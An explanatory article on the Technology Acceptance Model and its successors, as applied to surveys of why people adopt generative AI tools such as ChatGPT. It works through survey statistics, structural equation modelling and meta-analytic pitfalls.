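# The Technology Acceptance Model and the Adoption of AI Tools

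## What the Technology Acceptance Model says

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) is a theory of why individuals adopt or reject a new technology. Fred Davis developed it in the mid-1980s as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with office software in mind. In the model, a person's beliefs about whether a technology is useful and easy to use shape their intention to use it, and that intention shapes actual use. Researchers had tested the model on e-mail, spreadsheets and word processors long before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2023, it has been one of the most common frameworks in surveys on why people adopt generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or code on request.

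### One worker and one report

A hypothetical analyst in a city housing department owes her manager a ten-page report on rent arrears by Friday. Her employer has given her a chatbot account, but nobody has told her she must use it.

She may expect the chatbot to turn her notes into a passable draft of the report in ten minutes. This is perceived usefulness, which *Perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use, and user acceptance of information technology* (Davis, 1989) defines as the degree to which someone believes that a given system "would enhance his or her job performance". She may also expect that typing a request will be simple, but that getting the tone right may take six attempts. This is perceived ease of use, the degree to which she believes that using the system "would be free of effort".

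Her attitude is her overall evaluation of using the chatbot, favourable or unfavourable. Her intention ("behavioural intention" in the literature) is her stated plan, such as to draft the report with it on Wednesday. Her use is what she actually does on Wednesday. A researcher can measure use by asking her (self-reported use) or by reading the system's records (logged use), and the two measures can differ.

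Everything else about her situation, such as the training course she skipped, her age and the layout of the chat window, counts as an external variable. In the model, these variables matter only to the extent that they change one of the two beliefs. This is a strong claim, because it implies that if the department runs a workshop and more people then use the chatbot, the workshop must have made the tool look more useful or easier to use.

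Both beliefs can be wrong. The chatbot might invent an arrears figure that takes the analyst an afternoon to check. TAM is about what she does based on her beliefs, and Davis deliberately set aside whether using a system improves performance. A high usefulness score in a survey is therefore no evidence that the tool helps.

### The theory behind it

Davis took the skeleton of the model from social psychology. In the Theory of Reasoned Action, which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen set out most fully in a 1975 book, beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude helps to produce an intention, and the intention produces behaviour. Davis (1985), in *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, the dissertation that most later papers date to 1986, states the theory in three equations:

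Intention = w₁ × Attitude + w₂ × Subjective norm

Attitude = the sum, over all expected consequences, of (belief × evaluation)

Subjective norm = the sum, over all the people who matter, of (what they want × motivation to comply)

Subjective norm is a person's sense of whether the people important to them think they should do something. The University of Pennsylvania's short glossary *Theory of Reasoned Action* gives a typical survey item, in which respondents rate, from very true to very untrue, a statement about what "most people who are important to me" think.

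For example, suppose the analyst puts the chance that the chatbot will save her time at 0.8 and rates saving time at +3. She puts the chance that it will introduce errors at 0.5 and rates that at −2. Her attitude is then (0.8 × 3) + (0.5 × −2) = 1.4, which is mildly favourable. Her manager would like her to try the chatbot and she wants to please the manager, while a colleague despises chatbots but she doesn't much care what he thinks. The subjective norm is therefore mildly favourable too. The weights w₁ and w₂ come from a regression on many people's answers, and Fishbein and Ajzen expected them to vary between situations.

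They also insisted that every question match the behaviour in its target, action, context and time frame. A researcher who wants to predict who will buy a colour television within a year should ask people about buying one within a year, because their attitude towards televisions predicts much less. By this rule, researchers who ask people how they feel about artificial intelligence are measuring the wrong attitude to explain who drafts reports with a chatbot.

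### What Davis cut, and why

The cuts make most sense given how Davis wanted to use the model. Companies were spending heavily on software that staff could ignore, and they usually installed it for some weeks to see whether staff would use it. Davis instead proposed "user acceptance testing", which meant showing people a prototype, perhaps only on videotape, measuring how motivated they were to use it, and predicting their use from that. He was concerned with systems that employees use directly and at their own discretion.

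Fishbein and Ajzen told researchers to start each study by asking people which consequences came to mind, and to keep the five to nine most common. Davis instead chose two beliefs in advance from earlier research on computer use, which let researchers apply the same model to different systems. Two beliefs might not be enough, and Davis treated their sufficiency as a hypothesis. If a feature of a system changes people's attitude without changing either belief, the model is missing a belief.

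Davis also dropped the multiplication of beliefs by their evaluations. His reason is sound. Survey ratings have no true zero, so their products depend on an arbitrary choice of numbering. Suppose that, on scales from 1 to 7, one person rates a belief 6 and its evaluation 2, while another rates both 2. Their products are 12 and 4. If the same scales are numbered from −3 to +3, the first person's ratings become 2 and −2, the second's become −2 and −2, and the products become −4 and 4. The first person now has the lower product, although neither person changed an answer.

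TAM gives each belief its own regression weight instead of adding the beliefs into one total. This lets researchers see which belief matters more. They can also detect when a design change makes a program more useful but harder to operate, two effects that could cancel out in a single total.

Davis dropped subjective norm for a narrower reason. People seeing a prototype for the first time don't know what their boss thinks of it, so they could only guess if asked what the boss wants. That was reasonable in Davis's laboratory, but it is much less so for the housing analyst, who has heard what her manager, her colleagues and the newspapers say about chatbots. Davis also left intention out of the 1985 version, arguing that people need time to form one and that a questionnaire given right after a demonstration comes too soon.

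### The arrows

What remained was a set of four equations, which Davis drew as boxes and arrows:

Ease of use = effects of the system's features + error

Usefulness = effects of the system's features + a × Ease of use + error

Attitude = b × Ease of use + c × Usefulness + error

Use = d × Attitude + error

In the model, the system's features affect both beliefs, each belief affects attitude, and attitude affects use. Perceived ease of use also affects perceived usefulness, but not the reverse. Davis reasoned that part of anyone's job consists of operating the system, so making the system easier to operate speeds up that part and improves the job as a whole. A chatbot that takes an hour of prompting to save the analyst forty minutes of writing is useless because it is hard to use.

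In the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), ease of use affects attitude both directly and through usefulness. The direct effect is b. The indirect effect is a × c, where a is the effect of ease of use on usefulness and c is the effect of usefulness on attitude. The direct effect in a TAM study can therefore be weak even when ease of use matters a good deal. For example, with made-up values of 0.1 for b, 0.5 for a and 0.6 for c, the direct effect is only 0.1, but the total effect is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

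Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) restored intention to the model in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, which compared TAM with the Theory of Reasoned Action. In this version, attitude leads to intention, which leads to use. Usefulness also affects intention directly, because someone may dislike a tool and still plan to use it to get the work done.

The researchers followed 107 users of one system for 14 weeks. Intentions stated after a one-hour introduction correlated 0.35 with self-reported use 14 weeks later (a correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation). When intention and use were both measured at the end, the correlation was 0.63. The gap fits Davis's earlier worry about asking too soon, although part of it may come from asking both questions on the same occasion. By the end, usefulness alone explained more than half of the variation in intentions. Ease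 of use had a small effect that faded, and subjective norm had no effect. Usefulness and ease of use influenced intentions only partly through attitude.

If attitude carries only part of the beliefs' influence on intention, a simpler model can omit it. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) describes the final form of TAM, which excludes attitude to keep the model simple. In this form, the two beliefs directly influence intention, and intention influences use. Researchers still use versions with and without attitude, so two studies presented as tests of TAM may be testing different models.

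### The 1989 measurements

The model would not have spread without a questionnaire, which Davis provided in the other 1989 article. At the time, most subjective measures used in practice had not been validated. Davis wrote questions based on the two definitions, pretested them, and tried them on 152 users of four application programs across two studies. One study surveyed people who used software at work, and the other was a laboratory experiment in which 40 business students tried two graphics programs.

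The result was two scales of six questions each. The usefulness questions cover whether the system would help the respondent work faster, perform better, produce more, be more effective and do the job more easily, and whether it would be useful overall. The ease-of-use questions cover learning the system, getting it to do what one wants, how clear and how flexible it is, becoming skilful with it, and whether it is easy to use overall. Reliability, a figure that approaches 1 when people answer a set of questions consistently, was 0.98 for usefulness and 0.94 for ease of use. These values are very high, which is less surprising given how alike the questions are. The answers to the two sets still formed separate groups, even though one usefulness question contains the word "easier".

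| Belief | Correlation with self-reported current use (survey) | Correlation with self-predicted future use (experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.45 | 0.59 |

In both studies, usefulness correlated significantly more strongly with usage than ease of use did. People will put up with an awkward program if it does something they need, but ease of use can't make up for a program that does nothing for them. Davis's regressions also suggested that ease of use affects usage largely by raising usefulness, as the arrow between them in the model implies.

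Neither column contains logged use. The 0.85 relates students' opinions of a program they had just met to their predictions of their own use of it. That is closer to a link between belief and intention than between belief and behaviour, which matters when later papers cite Davis for having shown that usefulness predicts use.

Other researchers soon repeated the work. *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology* (Adams, Nelson and Todd, 1992) reports two studies. The first surveyed 118 people in ten organizations about voice mail and e-mail, and again found usefulness to be an important determinant of use. The second, in which 73 people rated a word processor, a spreadsheet and a graphics program, gave mixed results, with both usefulness and ease of use mattering. The scales held up in both studies, but the ranking of the two beliefs was less consistent, and the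 researchers looked to differences in the conditions of use to explain this.

### The successors and their vocabulary

The information systems scholar Alan Dennis imagined telling a manager that technology must be useful and easy to use for people to adopt it, and the manager replying "Duh!" Venkatesh and Bala (2008) repeat the joke in *Technology Acceptance Model 3 and a Research Agenda on Interventions* because they take the criticism seriously. Managers need to know what makes a technology seem useful or easy to use, but the original model represents those factors only as a box labeled "external variables."

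Venkatesh and Davis (2000) extended the model in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* to explain what makes a system seem useful. Their version, TAM2, restored subjective norm and added image, the belief that using the system raises one's standing. It also added three judgements about the work itself, which for the analyst are whether a chatbot applies to her kind of job (job relevance), whether it does the tasks well (output quality), and whether she could point to the results (result demonstrability). Job relevance should matter more when output quality is high. If a chatbot writes housing reports badly, it should not seem much more useful to her just because her job is to write them. Venkatesh and Davis tested the model three times with 156 people at four organizations, and it accounted for 40–60% of the variation in perceived usefulness and 34–52% in intentions.

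TAM3 added the causes of perceived ease of use. Venkatesh and Bala combined TAM2 with Venkatesh's earlier work on how people judge the difficulty of an unfamiliar system. People first judge it by their confidence with computers, their anxiety and playfulness in using them, and their sense of whether help is available. After some hands-on experience, they adjust that judgment according to how enjoyable the system is and how much effort it objectively takes. In TAM3, none of the causes of ease of use directly affects usefulness, and none of the other causes of usefulness affects ease of use.

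The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT, was a merger. By 2003 researchers could choose among eight competing models with 32 constructs between them, many of them near-duplicates under different names. Venkatesh and colleagues tested all eight on the same employees in four organizations over six months and then boiled them down to four determinants:

- Performance expectancy is the belief that the system will bring gains in job performance.
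- Effort expectancy is the ease that a person associates with using it.
- Social influence is the perception that important others think one should use it.
- Facilitating conditions are the organizational and technical support that a person believes to exist.

In the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence affect people's intention to use a technology, while facilitating conditions affect use directly. The earlier models that UTAUT combined had explained between 17% and 53% of the variation in intentions. UTAUT explained 69%, and 70% in two further organizations. Part of that gain comes from letting the strength of these effects vary with gender, age, experience and whether use is voluntary.

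In 2012, Venkatesh, James Thong and Xin Xu published UTAUT2, which adapted the theory from employees to consumers. It added hedonic motivation (the enjoyment of using the technology), price value and habit, and it let facilitating conditions affect intention as well as use. All three additions seem relevant to a chatbot that many people pay for themselves and open out of habit.

Studies of AI tools draw on all these vocabularies, often mixing them in one diagram, so a rough dictionary helps.

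| TAM family | UTAUT family | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | Performance expectancy | Close, though the UTAUT term is wider |
| Perceived ease of use | Effort expectancy | Very close |
| Subjective norm and image (TAM2) | Social influence | Close |
| Perception of external control (TAM3) | Facilitating conditions | Close |
| Perceived enjoyment (TAM3) | Hedonic motivation (UTAUT2) | Similar idea in a different place: enjoyment feeds ease of use in TAM3, hedonic motivation feeds intention directly |
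| Attitude (early TAM) | None | |
| None | Price value, habit (UTAUT2) | |

Usefulness and performance expectancy are similar enough for comparing results, and reviewers routinely pool the two, but they aren't identical. Venkatesh and colleagues built performance expectancy from five older constructs, one of which is measured with questions about getting a promotion or a raise. The analyst could believe that a chatbot would improve her report without expecting it to help her get a raise.

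Davis and colleagues found no effect of subjective norm, or perceived social pressure, in 1989. When Venkatesh and colleagues later compared the eight models, social influence had a significant effect on intention where the employer required use, but not where use was voluntary. This suggests that the 1989 result applies to voluntary use, and that we can infer little from it about offices where the manager has made the chatbot compulsory.

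### Why researchers reached for it when ChatGPT appeared

Researchers probably chose the model to study ChatGPT for practical reasons. By replacing "the system" with "ChatGPT" in Davis's questions, they could quickly have twelve tested questions. The questions work for people who are new to a technology because Davis designed them for prototypes. They also don't require a company's usage records, which OpenAI was not sharing. In the early months, most use of ChatGPT by students and office workers was voluntary, which is the situation Davis had in mind.

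Researchers also had many earlier results to draw on. Venkatesh and Bala counted more than 5,000 Google Scholar citations of the two founding articles by December 2007. Someone measuring the usefulness of ChatGPT in 2023 could compare the result with decades of figures for other software, which a new scale made for chatbots would not have allowed.

*Predicting User Intentions* (Mathieson, 1991) compared TAM with the Theory of Planned Behavior, Ajzen's extension of the Theory of Reasoned Action that adds a person's sense of control over the behaviour. Both predicted intentions well, TAM slightly better. TAM was also easier to apply, but it supplied only very general information about what users thought of a system. This lack of detail is probably a bigger problem for a chatbot than it was for a spreadsheet, because a chatbot does so many different things. The housing analyst may think it excellent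 for smoothing her prose and worthless for the arrears figures. If asked whether it would be useful in her job, she has to combine both opinions into one rating on a seven-point scale.

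## How survey answers become a model of AI adoption

Most of what researchers report about AI adoption is based on ratings like the housing analyst's, say a 5 out of 7. The steps for turning a few hundred such ratings into a statement like "usefulness predicts intention with a coefficient of 0.42" vary little between studies. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, Pitts and Motamedi (2026) applied these steps to survey answers from 229 undergraduates and published enough figures for a reader to redo parts of the arithmetic.

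### From Davis's questions to a scale

Researchers adapt Davis's questions by inserting the names of the tool and the task and choosing an answer scale. In *Avatars in Mental Health*, a survey about avatars in psychotherapy, clinicians answered on a seven-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". Pitts and Motamedi used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

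Researchers often change more than the names in Davis's questions. Pitts and Motamedi's four usefulness questions cover whether a chatbot would be a useful tool while learning, reduce frustration, give valuable support when needed, and be "of use". They leave out Davis's questions about speed and performance. *Digital Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (2026), which covers 1,001 users in Saudi Arabia, stays closer to Davis, with questions on performance, efficiency and the quality of results. A student who finds a chatbot comforting but no help with her grades would score higher on the first scale than on the second, although both are labeled "perceived usefulness".

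Researchers ask several questions per belief because any one answer reflects passing moods and private readings of a word, and averaging cancels some of that out. This only helps if the questions measure the same thing. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha. For k questions whose answers have an average correlation of r with each other, it is roughly:

alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Pitts and Motamedi's four ease-of-use questions have an alpha of 0.846, which implies an average correlation of about 0.58 between the questions. The customary minimum for alpha is 0.70, which *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of software developers in small and medium-sized Italian firms, also uses.

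Alpha rises with the number of questions, even if the average correlation between answers stays the same. In *Large Language Model–Powered 3D Avatars to Train Shared Decision-Making*, 24 medical students answered three questions about how easy an AI avatar was to use. Alpha was 0.690, just short of the minimum. Six questions with the same average correlation would have reached about 0.82. Researchers can also raise alpha by asking nearly the same question more than once. In two of their intention questions, Pitts and Motamedi asked students whether they would use a chatbot if a course allowed it and whether they predicted that they would. Alpha for intention was 0.947.

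A related figure, the loading, is the correlation between one question and its scale. A question with a loading of 0.70 shares about half of its variation with the scale (0.70² = 0.49). One ease-of-use question, about whether the student could easily understand a chatbot, had a loading of 0.691, while the other three were above 0.85. Two of those three are about communicating with a chatbot, and typing a request is different from understanding the reply. Pitts and Motamedi kept the question because the scale as a whole passed.

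### Checking that two scales measure two things

A reliable usefulness scale might still measure the same thing as the trust scale, so Pitts and Motamedi ran two standard checks. One, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, requires the square root of the average of a scale's squared loadings to exceed the scale's correlation with every other scale. For usefulness, the square root was 0.884 and the highest correlation, with trust, was 0.827, so the scale passed.

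The heterotrait–monotrait ratio compares the correlations between questions from different scales with the correlations between questions from the same scale. A ratio near 1 means that the answers barely distinguish the two beliefs. For trust and usefulness it was 0.904, just above the usual limit of 0.90. Pitts and Motamedi acknowledged the overlap but kept both scales because the confidence interval, 0.850 to 0.948, excluded 1. This is a weak test, because two scales can differ and still overlap so much that it is hard to separate their effects in a regression.

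### The equations, worked through

A structural equation model joins the measurement part (which questions belong to which belief) to a structural part (which belief affects which). Without attitude and use, the structural part of TAM is two equations:

Usefulness = a × Ease + error

Intention = b × Usefulness + c × Ease + error

Researchers first rescale every variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The letters are then path coefficients. If two people find a chatbot equally easy to use, but one rates its usefulness one standard deviation higher, the model predicts that her intention to use it will be b standard deviations higher.

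Suppose a survey gives these illustrative correlations: 0.56 between usefulness and intention, 0.49 between ease and intention, and 0.53 between usefulness and ease.

**The effect of ease on usefulness.** With a single predictor, the standardised coefficient equals the correlation, so a = 0.53.

**The direct effects on intention.** Each belief's correlation with intention is its own coefficient plus whatever it picks up through its correlation with the other belief:

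0.56 = b + 0.53c

0.49 = c + 0.53b

From the second line, c = 0.49 − 0.53b. Putting that into the first gives 0.56 = b + 0.26 − 0.28b, so 0.72b = 0.30 and b ≈ 0.42. Then c = 0.49 − (0.53 × 0.42) ≈ 0.27.

The explained variance is the sum of each coefficient multiplied by its matching correlation: (0.42 × 0.56) + (0.27 × 0.49) ≈ 0.37. The two beliefs therefore account for 37% of the variation in intention. Predictions of a person's intention based on both beliefs will still typically be off by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for guessing the average every time.

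Ease also has an indirect effect, through usefulness, of a × b = 0.53 × 0.42 ≈ 0.22. Adding this to the direct effect of 0.27 gives a total effect of 0.49.

In this model, the total always equals the correlation that the calculation began with. Researchers who report that ease of use works partly through usefulness have divided one correlation into two parts. The division depends on their assumption that ease affects usefulness and not the reverse.

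### What extra predictors do to a coefficient

The same steps work on Pitts and Motamedi's published correlations, which are 0.799, 0.672 and 0.746 in the same order. But their model also used trust, subjective norm and enjoyment to predict intention.

| | Illustrative example | Students, TAM's two beliefs | Students, all five predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness → intention | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.385 |
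| Ease → intention | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.142 |
| Explained variance | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Adding trust, social pressure and enjoyment to the model raised the explained variance by about five percentage points and cut the usefulness coefficient by more than 40%, even though the students' answers were the same. The coefficient now reflects differences between students who vary in perceived usefulness but match on ease and the three added predictors. Such students are scarce, because the other four predictors account for about 80% of the variation in usefulness. This overlap also makes the coefficient's standard error more than twice as large as it would be if usefulness were unrelated to the other predictors. A drop from 0.67 in one paper to 0.39 in another may therefore mean only that the second model included more predictors, so the plain correlations are safer to compare.

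Pitts and Motamedi listed the ease hypothesis as "not supported" because its coefficient of 0.142 had a p-value of 0.069. That p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.30. Under the benchmarks they adopted, 0.25 is a large effect, so the survey was too small to rule out either no effect or a large one.

### Two ways to estimate the model

Pitts and Motamedi used partial least squares, as did the Saudi and Italian studies. The software scores each respondent on each scale by taking a weighted average of their answers, and it adjusts the weights repeatedly until they stabilize. It then runs ordinary regressions on the scores. To estimate the uncertainty, it draws 5,000 new samples from the original respondents, with replacement, and refits the model to each.

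The older, covariance-based method models each answer as a loading times an unobserved belief, plus error. Without computing scores, it finds the loadings and path coefficients that best reproduce the covariances among the answers to all the questions. Because error has its own term, the path coefficients describe the relationships between beliefs with that error removed.

This can change the results a good deal. Suppose each scale in the worked example has a reliability of 0.80. Dividing the correlations by 0.80 to correct for the weakening effect of noise gives 0.70, 0.61 and 0.66. The same steps then yield coefficients of 0.52 and 0.27. Usefulness still has the larger coefficient, but the explained variance rises from 0.37 to 0.53 with no change in the survey answers.

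*The choice of structural equation modeling technique matters* uses a simulation to show that the choice of method can matter substantially. It is a reply to Dash and Paul, who concluded in 2021 that the choice doesn't matter. Where researchers assume that an underlying belief causes the survey answers, the paper recommends the covariance-based method or consistent partial least squares, a corrected version of partial least squares. Plain partial least squares isn't suitable in that case. TAM researchers normally make that assumption, and the study of Italian developers states it explicitly. Its stated reasons for using partial least squares are that the method suits theory development and can handle complex models.

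The method also appeals to researchers because it allows small samples. Under the "10-times" guideline that Pitts and Motamedi cite, a model in which five factors directly predict intention needs only 50 respondents. The guideline does not account for the size of the effect the researcher hopes to detect.

Methodologists disagree about how serious these problems are. Cadogan and Lee argued in 2022 that partial least squares may be unfit for scientific studies, and Henseler and Schuberth, in *Partial least squares as a tool for scientific inquiry*, disputed parts of their case. Studies also differ in whether they report how well the whole model fits the data. Pitts and Motamedi do, while *(AI peers) are people learning from the same standpoint* (2025), a study of AI characters in a science lesson, omits model fit as unsuitable for judging partial least squares.

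### What a single survey leaves open

Good fit would prove little about the direction of the arrows in TAM's two equations, because three coefficients can always reproduce three correlations exactly, even with the arrows reversed. Suppose people first decide to use a chatbot, perhaps because everyone on their course does, and then persuade themselves that it is useful. Predicting usefulness from intention and ease, using the correlations in the worked example, gives coefficients of 0.40 for intention and 0.34 for ease, with an explained variance of 0.40. This reversed model explains slightly more of its outcome than TAM does, and the survey provides no evidence for one over the other.

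A third factor could also produce the correlations. If a department gives some students paid accounts and a good workshop, those students may rate the chatbot as more useful and also plan to use it more. The coefficient b would then be positive even if changing students' opinions of the chatbot's usefulness had no effect on their plans. Recording which students received this support and adding that to the model would help, but only with that one factor.

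Causal wording is common nonetheless. Gelibolu (2026), in *Determinants of Higher Education Students’ Use of Generative AI Chatbots*, surveyed 303 students once and concluded that sustained use improves academic and personal outcomes. But students who get good results from chatbots have more reason to keep using them, which would produce the same positive coefficient.

Most of these studies also do not measure actual use. Ramli, Hashim and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education And TVET*, reviewed 23 studies of students and found that the main outcome was overwhelmingly intention. O'Dea, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Technology Acceptance Models still fit for purpose?*, find that the models clearly predict intention well, but that the evidence that they predict actual use is weaker.

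The Saudi survey's diagram includes a box for "actual use", but this was measured by a single statement, that the respondent frequently uses generative AI in daily activities, which people rated from 1 to 5 in the same questionnaire as everything else. The path from intention to this rating was 0.749, and the paper concludes that intentions "almost automatically translated into actual use". But the intention questions were about future use, and a plan to use a chatbot next month cannot have caused a habit that already exists. More likely, people who already use these tools a lot expect to continue.

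### Who answers the questionnaire

Pitts and Motamedi's respondents all attended one large public university. Their average age was 20, 90% had used a chatbot before, and 63% used one daily or weekly. Only 5.68%, or 13 people, reported no use. The Saudi survey used an online non-probability sample, meaning that each person's chance of selection was unknown, and targeted people who already used generative AI in their daily routines.

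Researchers can't use convenience samples like these to estimate what share of a population uses AI. They can still estimate the link between two beliefs fairly well if that link is similar among people they didn't reach, but this is doubtful when the sample consists mostly of current users.

The first is that users differ less in their opinions than the public does, because most people who think a chatbot is useless have stopped using it or never started. Suppose the correlation between usefulness and intention is 0.56 in the whole population, but usefulness ratings vary only 60% as much among the users surveyed. The correlation in the sample would fall to about 0.38, even though a one-point difference in usefulness rating would still go with the same difference in intention as in the whole population.

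Selection also distorts the correlation between perceived ease of use and perceived usefulness. People who find a chatbot hard to use will probably keep using it only if they find it very useful. Many users who find it hard to use therefore also find it useful, so the correlation is weaker among users than in the population.

A users-only survey also measures continued use rather than adoption, which is the step from not using a tool to using it. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day and agrees that they "plan to continue" has already taken that step. To learn why people take it, researchers need to include people who haven't, and there are such people even on campuses. Pitts and Motamedi cite a study of engineering undergraduates in which 40.2% reported limited or no use of generative AI in their design projects, with doubts about the reliability of its output among their reasons. Pitts and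 Motamedi's own survey had 13 non-users, too few to estimate a separate model for them.

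## How strongly perceived usefulness predicts the intention to use AI

How strongly perceived usefulness predicts the intention to use AI varies widely between surveys. In *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 19 student surveys in which the link between the two ranged from −0.03 to 0.70. At the low end, students who rated a chatbot as more useful were no more likely to plan on using it, while at the high end, perceived usefulness predicted intention well.

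A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The meta-analyses of AI tools since 2024 all find a positive average link between perceived usefulness and the intention to use AI, ranging from 0.26 to 0.56.

### The pooled figures

*Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest average correlation between usefulness and intention, 0.558 across 29 results (95% confidence interval 0.495 to 0.615). It covers 30 studies of ChatGPT, with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries, found through a search of English-language articles in business, management and accounting. Squaring the correlation gives 0.31, so usefulness accounts for about 31% of the variation in intention.

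Santini and colleagues also fitted a version of TAM that includes attitude. The direct path from usefulness to intention was 0.360. The path from usefulness to attitude was 0.345, and the path from attitude to intention was 0.431, so the indirect effect is about 0.15 (the paper gives 0.141). The total effect is about 0.50, most of it direct. Davis and colleagues similarly found in 1989 that attitude accounted for only part of the influence of usefulness on intention.

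Diao and colleagues searched in English and Chinese for studies of students up to May 2024. Across 19 results covering 7,969 students, the link between perceived usefulness and intention to use AI averaged 0.389. They counted several related beliefs as usefulness, including performance expectancy and "learning value".

*Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (July 2026) is a meta-analysis that covers only studies from 2026 that used partial least squares. A search returned 151 records, of which 119 qualified, but only 11 to 20 of them contributed to each of the six links in the analysis. The meta-analysis pools path coefficients instead of correlations. The average path coefficient from perceived usefulness to intention is 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.41.

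The correlation between perceived usefulness and the intention to use AI was lowest among university teachers. *Faculty Acceptance of Generative AI in Higher Education* (Alotaibi, 2026) pooled ten surveys with 3,006 respondents in total and found an average correlation of 0.26. Usefulness correlated more strongly with attitude, at 0.40.

| | Type of figure | Usefulness | Ease of use | Social influence | Attitude |
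|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santini and colleagues, ChatGPT studies | Correlation | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Diao and colleagues, students | Correlation, partly converted from path coefficients | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* | Path coefficient | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Alotaibi, university teachers | Correlation | 0.26 | Smaller | Smaller | – |

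Each figure in the table shows how strongly a factor is linked with intention. The three values for attitude match, probably by coincidence. Diao and colleagues' 0.58 is an average of ten results that range from −0.06 to 0.90.

Two other meta-analyses focus on how the beliefs relate to each other. *Understanding factors influencing AI adoption in education* (2025) combines 17 studies in a single model. Ease of use strongly predicted usefulness, and both beliefs predicted attitude and intention, consistent with TAM.

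*The Role of Trust and Attitudes in the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies of 36,403 adults. In its model, usefulness affects intention through trust (0.75 × 0.43 ≈ 0.32), while performance expectancy affects it through attitude (0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30). Performance expectancy is UTAUT's name for nearly the same belief as usefulness, so the two routes may have more to do with which questionnaire each research team picked than with separate processes in people's minds.

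### Why the averages differ

Much of the gap between 0.56 and 0.33 comes from comparing two different statistics. A correlation includes everything that usefulness shares with the other beliefs, while a path coefficient leaves that out. The model of Santini and colleagues shows how much this matters. It starts from pooled correlations of 0.539 between usefulness and intention, 0.570 between attitude and intention, and 0.598 between usefulness and attitude. With usefulness and attitude as the only predictors, the path from usefulness to intention is:

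(0.539 − 0.570 × 0.598) / (1 − 0.598²) ≈ 0.31

The correlation between perceived usefulness and the intention to use AI is 0.54, but the path coefficient is only 0.31 when attitude is added as a predictor. The published path coefficient of 0.360 is slightly higher because the software estimates all the links in a larger model together. A meta-analysis of correlations could therefore report 0.54 while a meta-analysis of path coefficients reports 0.31 for the same respondents.

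Path coefficients are also hard to average because they usually shrink as researchers add predictors, as in Pitts and Motamedi's student survey. An average of 0.33 over many surveys combines models that control for attitude, trust or habit with models that don't, and the surveys disagree partly because of this difference.

Another difference arises when a study reports path coefficients but no correlations. Diao and colleagues converted them with a rule of thumb from 2005:

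correlation ≈ path coefficient + 0.05 (for coefficients of zero or more)

The rule leaves negative coefficients unchanged. In Pitts and Motamedi's five-predictor model, it converts the usefulness coefficient of 0.385 into an estimated correlation of 0.435, but the correlation they published is 0.799.

The rule can also change which belief looks more important. *To use or not to use?*, a study of doctoral students who write with ChatGPT, reports correlations with intention of 0.632 for usefulness and 0.590 for ease of use. For what appears to be the same survey, Diao and colleagues list coefficients of 0.577 for usefulness and 0.689 for ease of use. Adding 0.05 to each coefficient gives estimated correlations of 0.63 and 0.74. The estimate for usefulness nearly matches the published correlation, but the estimate for ease of use is 0.15 too high, which puts ease of use ahead of usefulness.

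In *Using Beta Coefficients to Impute Missing Correlations in Meta-Analysis Research*, Roth, Le and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of conversion in simulations and on a published meta-analysis. It could bias the average a good deal, and it caused even more bias in the estimate of how much true correlations vary. Using only the correlations that studies report was often much more accurate and almost never less accurate. Santini and colleagues also converted path coefficients and other statistics where correlations were missing, so their 0.558 isn't a pure average of reported correlations either.

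Alotaibi's correlation may be less than half of Santini and colleagues' because its respondents were teachers. The choice of statistic doesn't explain the difference. A lecturer who thinks a chatbot would speed up her own work may still avoid it because of what it does to her students' essays, and such cases weaken the link between usefulness and intention. But Alotaibi covered only ten surveys and found large differences between them, so the correlation of 0.26 isn't enough to conclude that usefulness matters half as much to teachers as to other people.

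### How far the link varies between studies

Santini and colleagues describe the effects of usefulness and ease of use on intention as "highly consistent". Their evidence is the fail-safe N, which for usefulness is 109,149. This is the number of missing studies with an average result of zero that would have to exist before the pooled effect stopped being statistically significant. To calculate it, researchers express each study's result as a z-score (roughly, the estimate divided by its standard error) and then use:

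fail-safe N = (sum of the z-scores)² / 2.706 − number of studies

The fail-safe N depends on the sum of the z-scores, not on how they are spread across studies. If 20 surveys of 400 people each all find a correlation of 0.30, the fail-safe N is about 5,600. It is still about 5,600 if ten of the surveys find a correlation of 0.55 and the other ten find a correlation of zero. A large value is therefore good evidence that the average correlation isn't zero, but not that the effect is consistent.

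The statistics that do address consistency begin with Q, which measures how far the results scatter around their average relative to the scatter that sampling error would produce. If all 29 surveys had the same true correlation, Q would be around 28. It was 725.5. The excess as a share of the total is known as I²:

I² = (725.5 − 28) / 725.5 ≈ 0.96

About 96% of the variation between the results therefore reflects real differences between studies, and the rest is sampling error. Santini and colleagues attribute these differences to the studies' varying countries, industries, samples and ways of measuring, and they looked for moderators.

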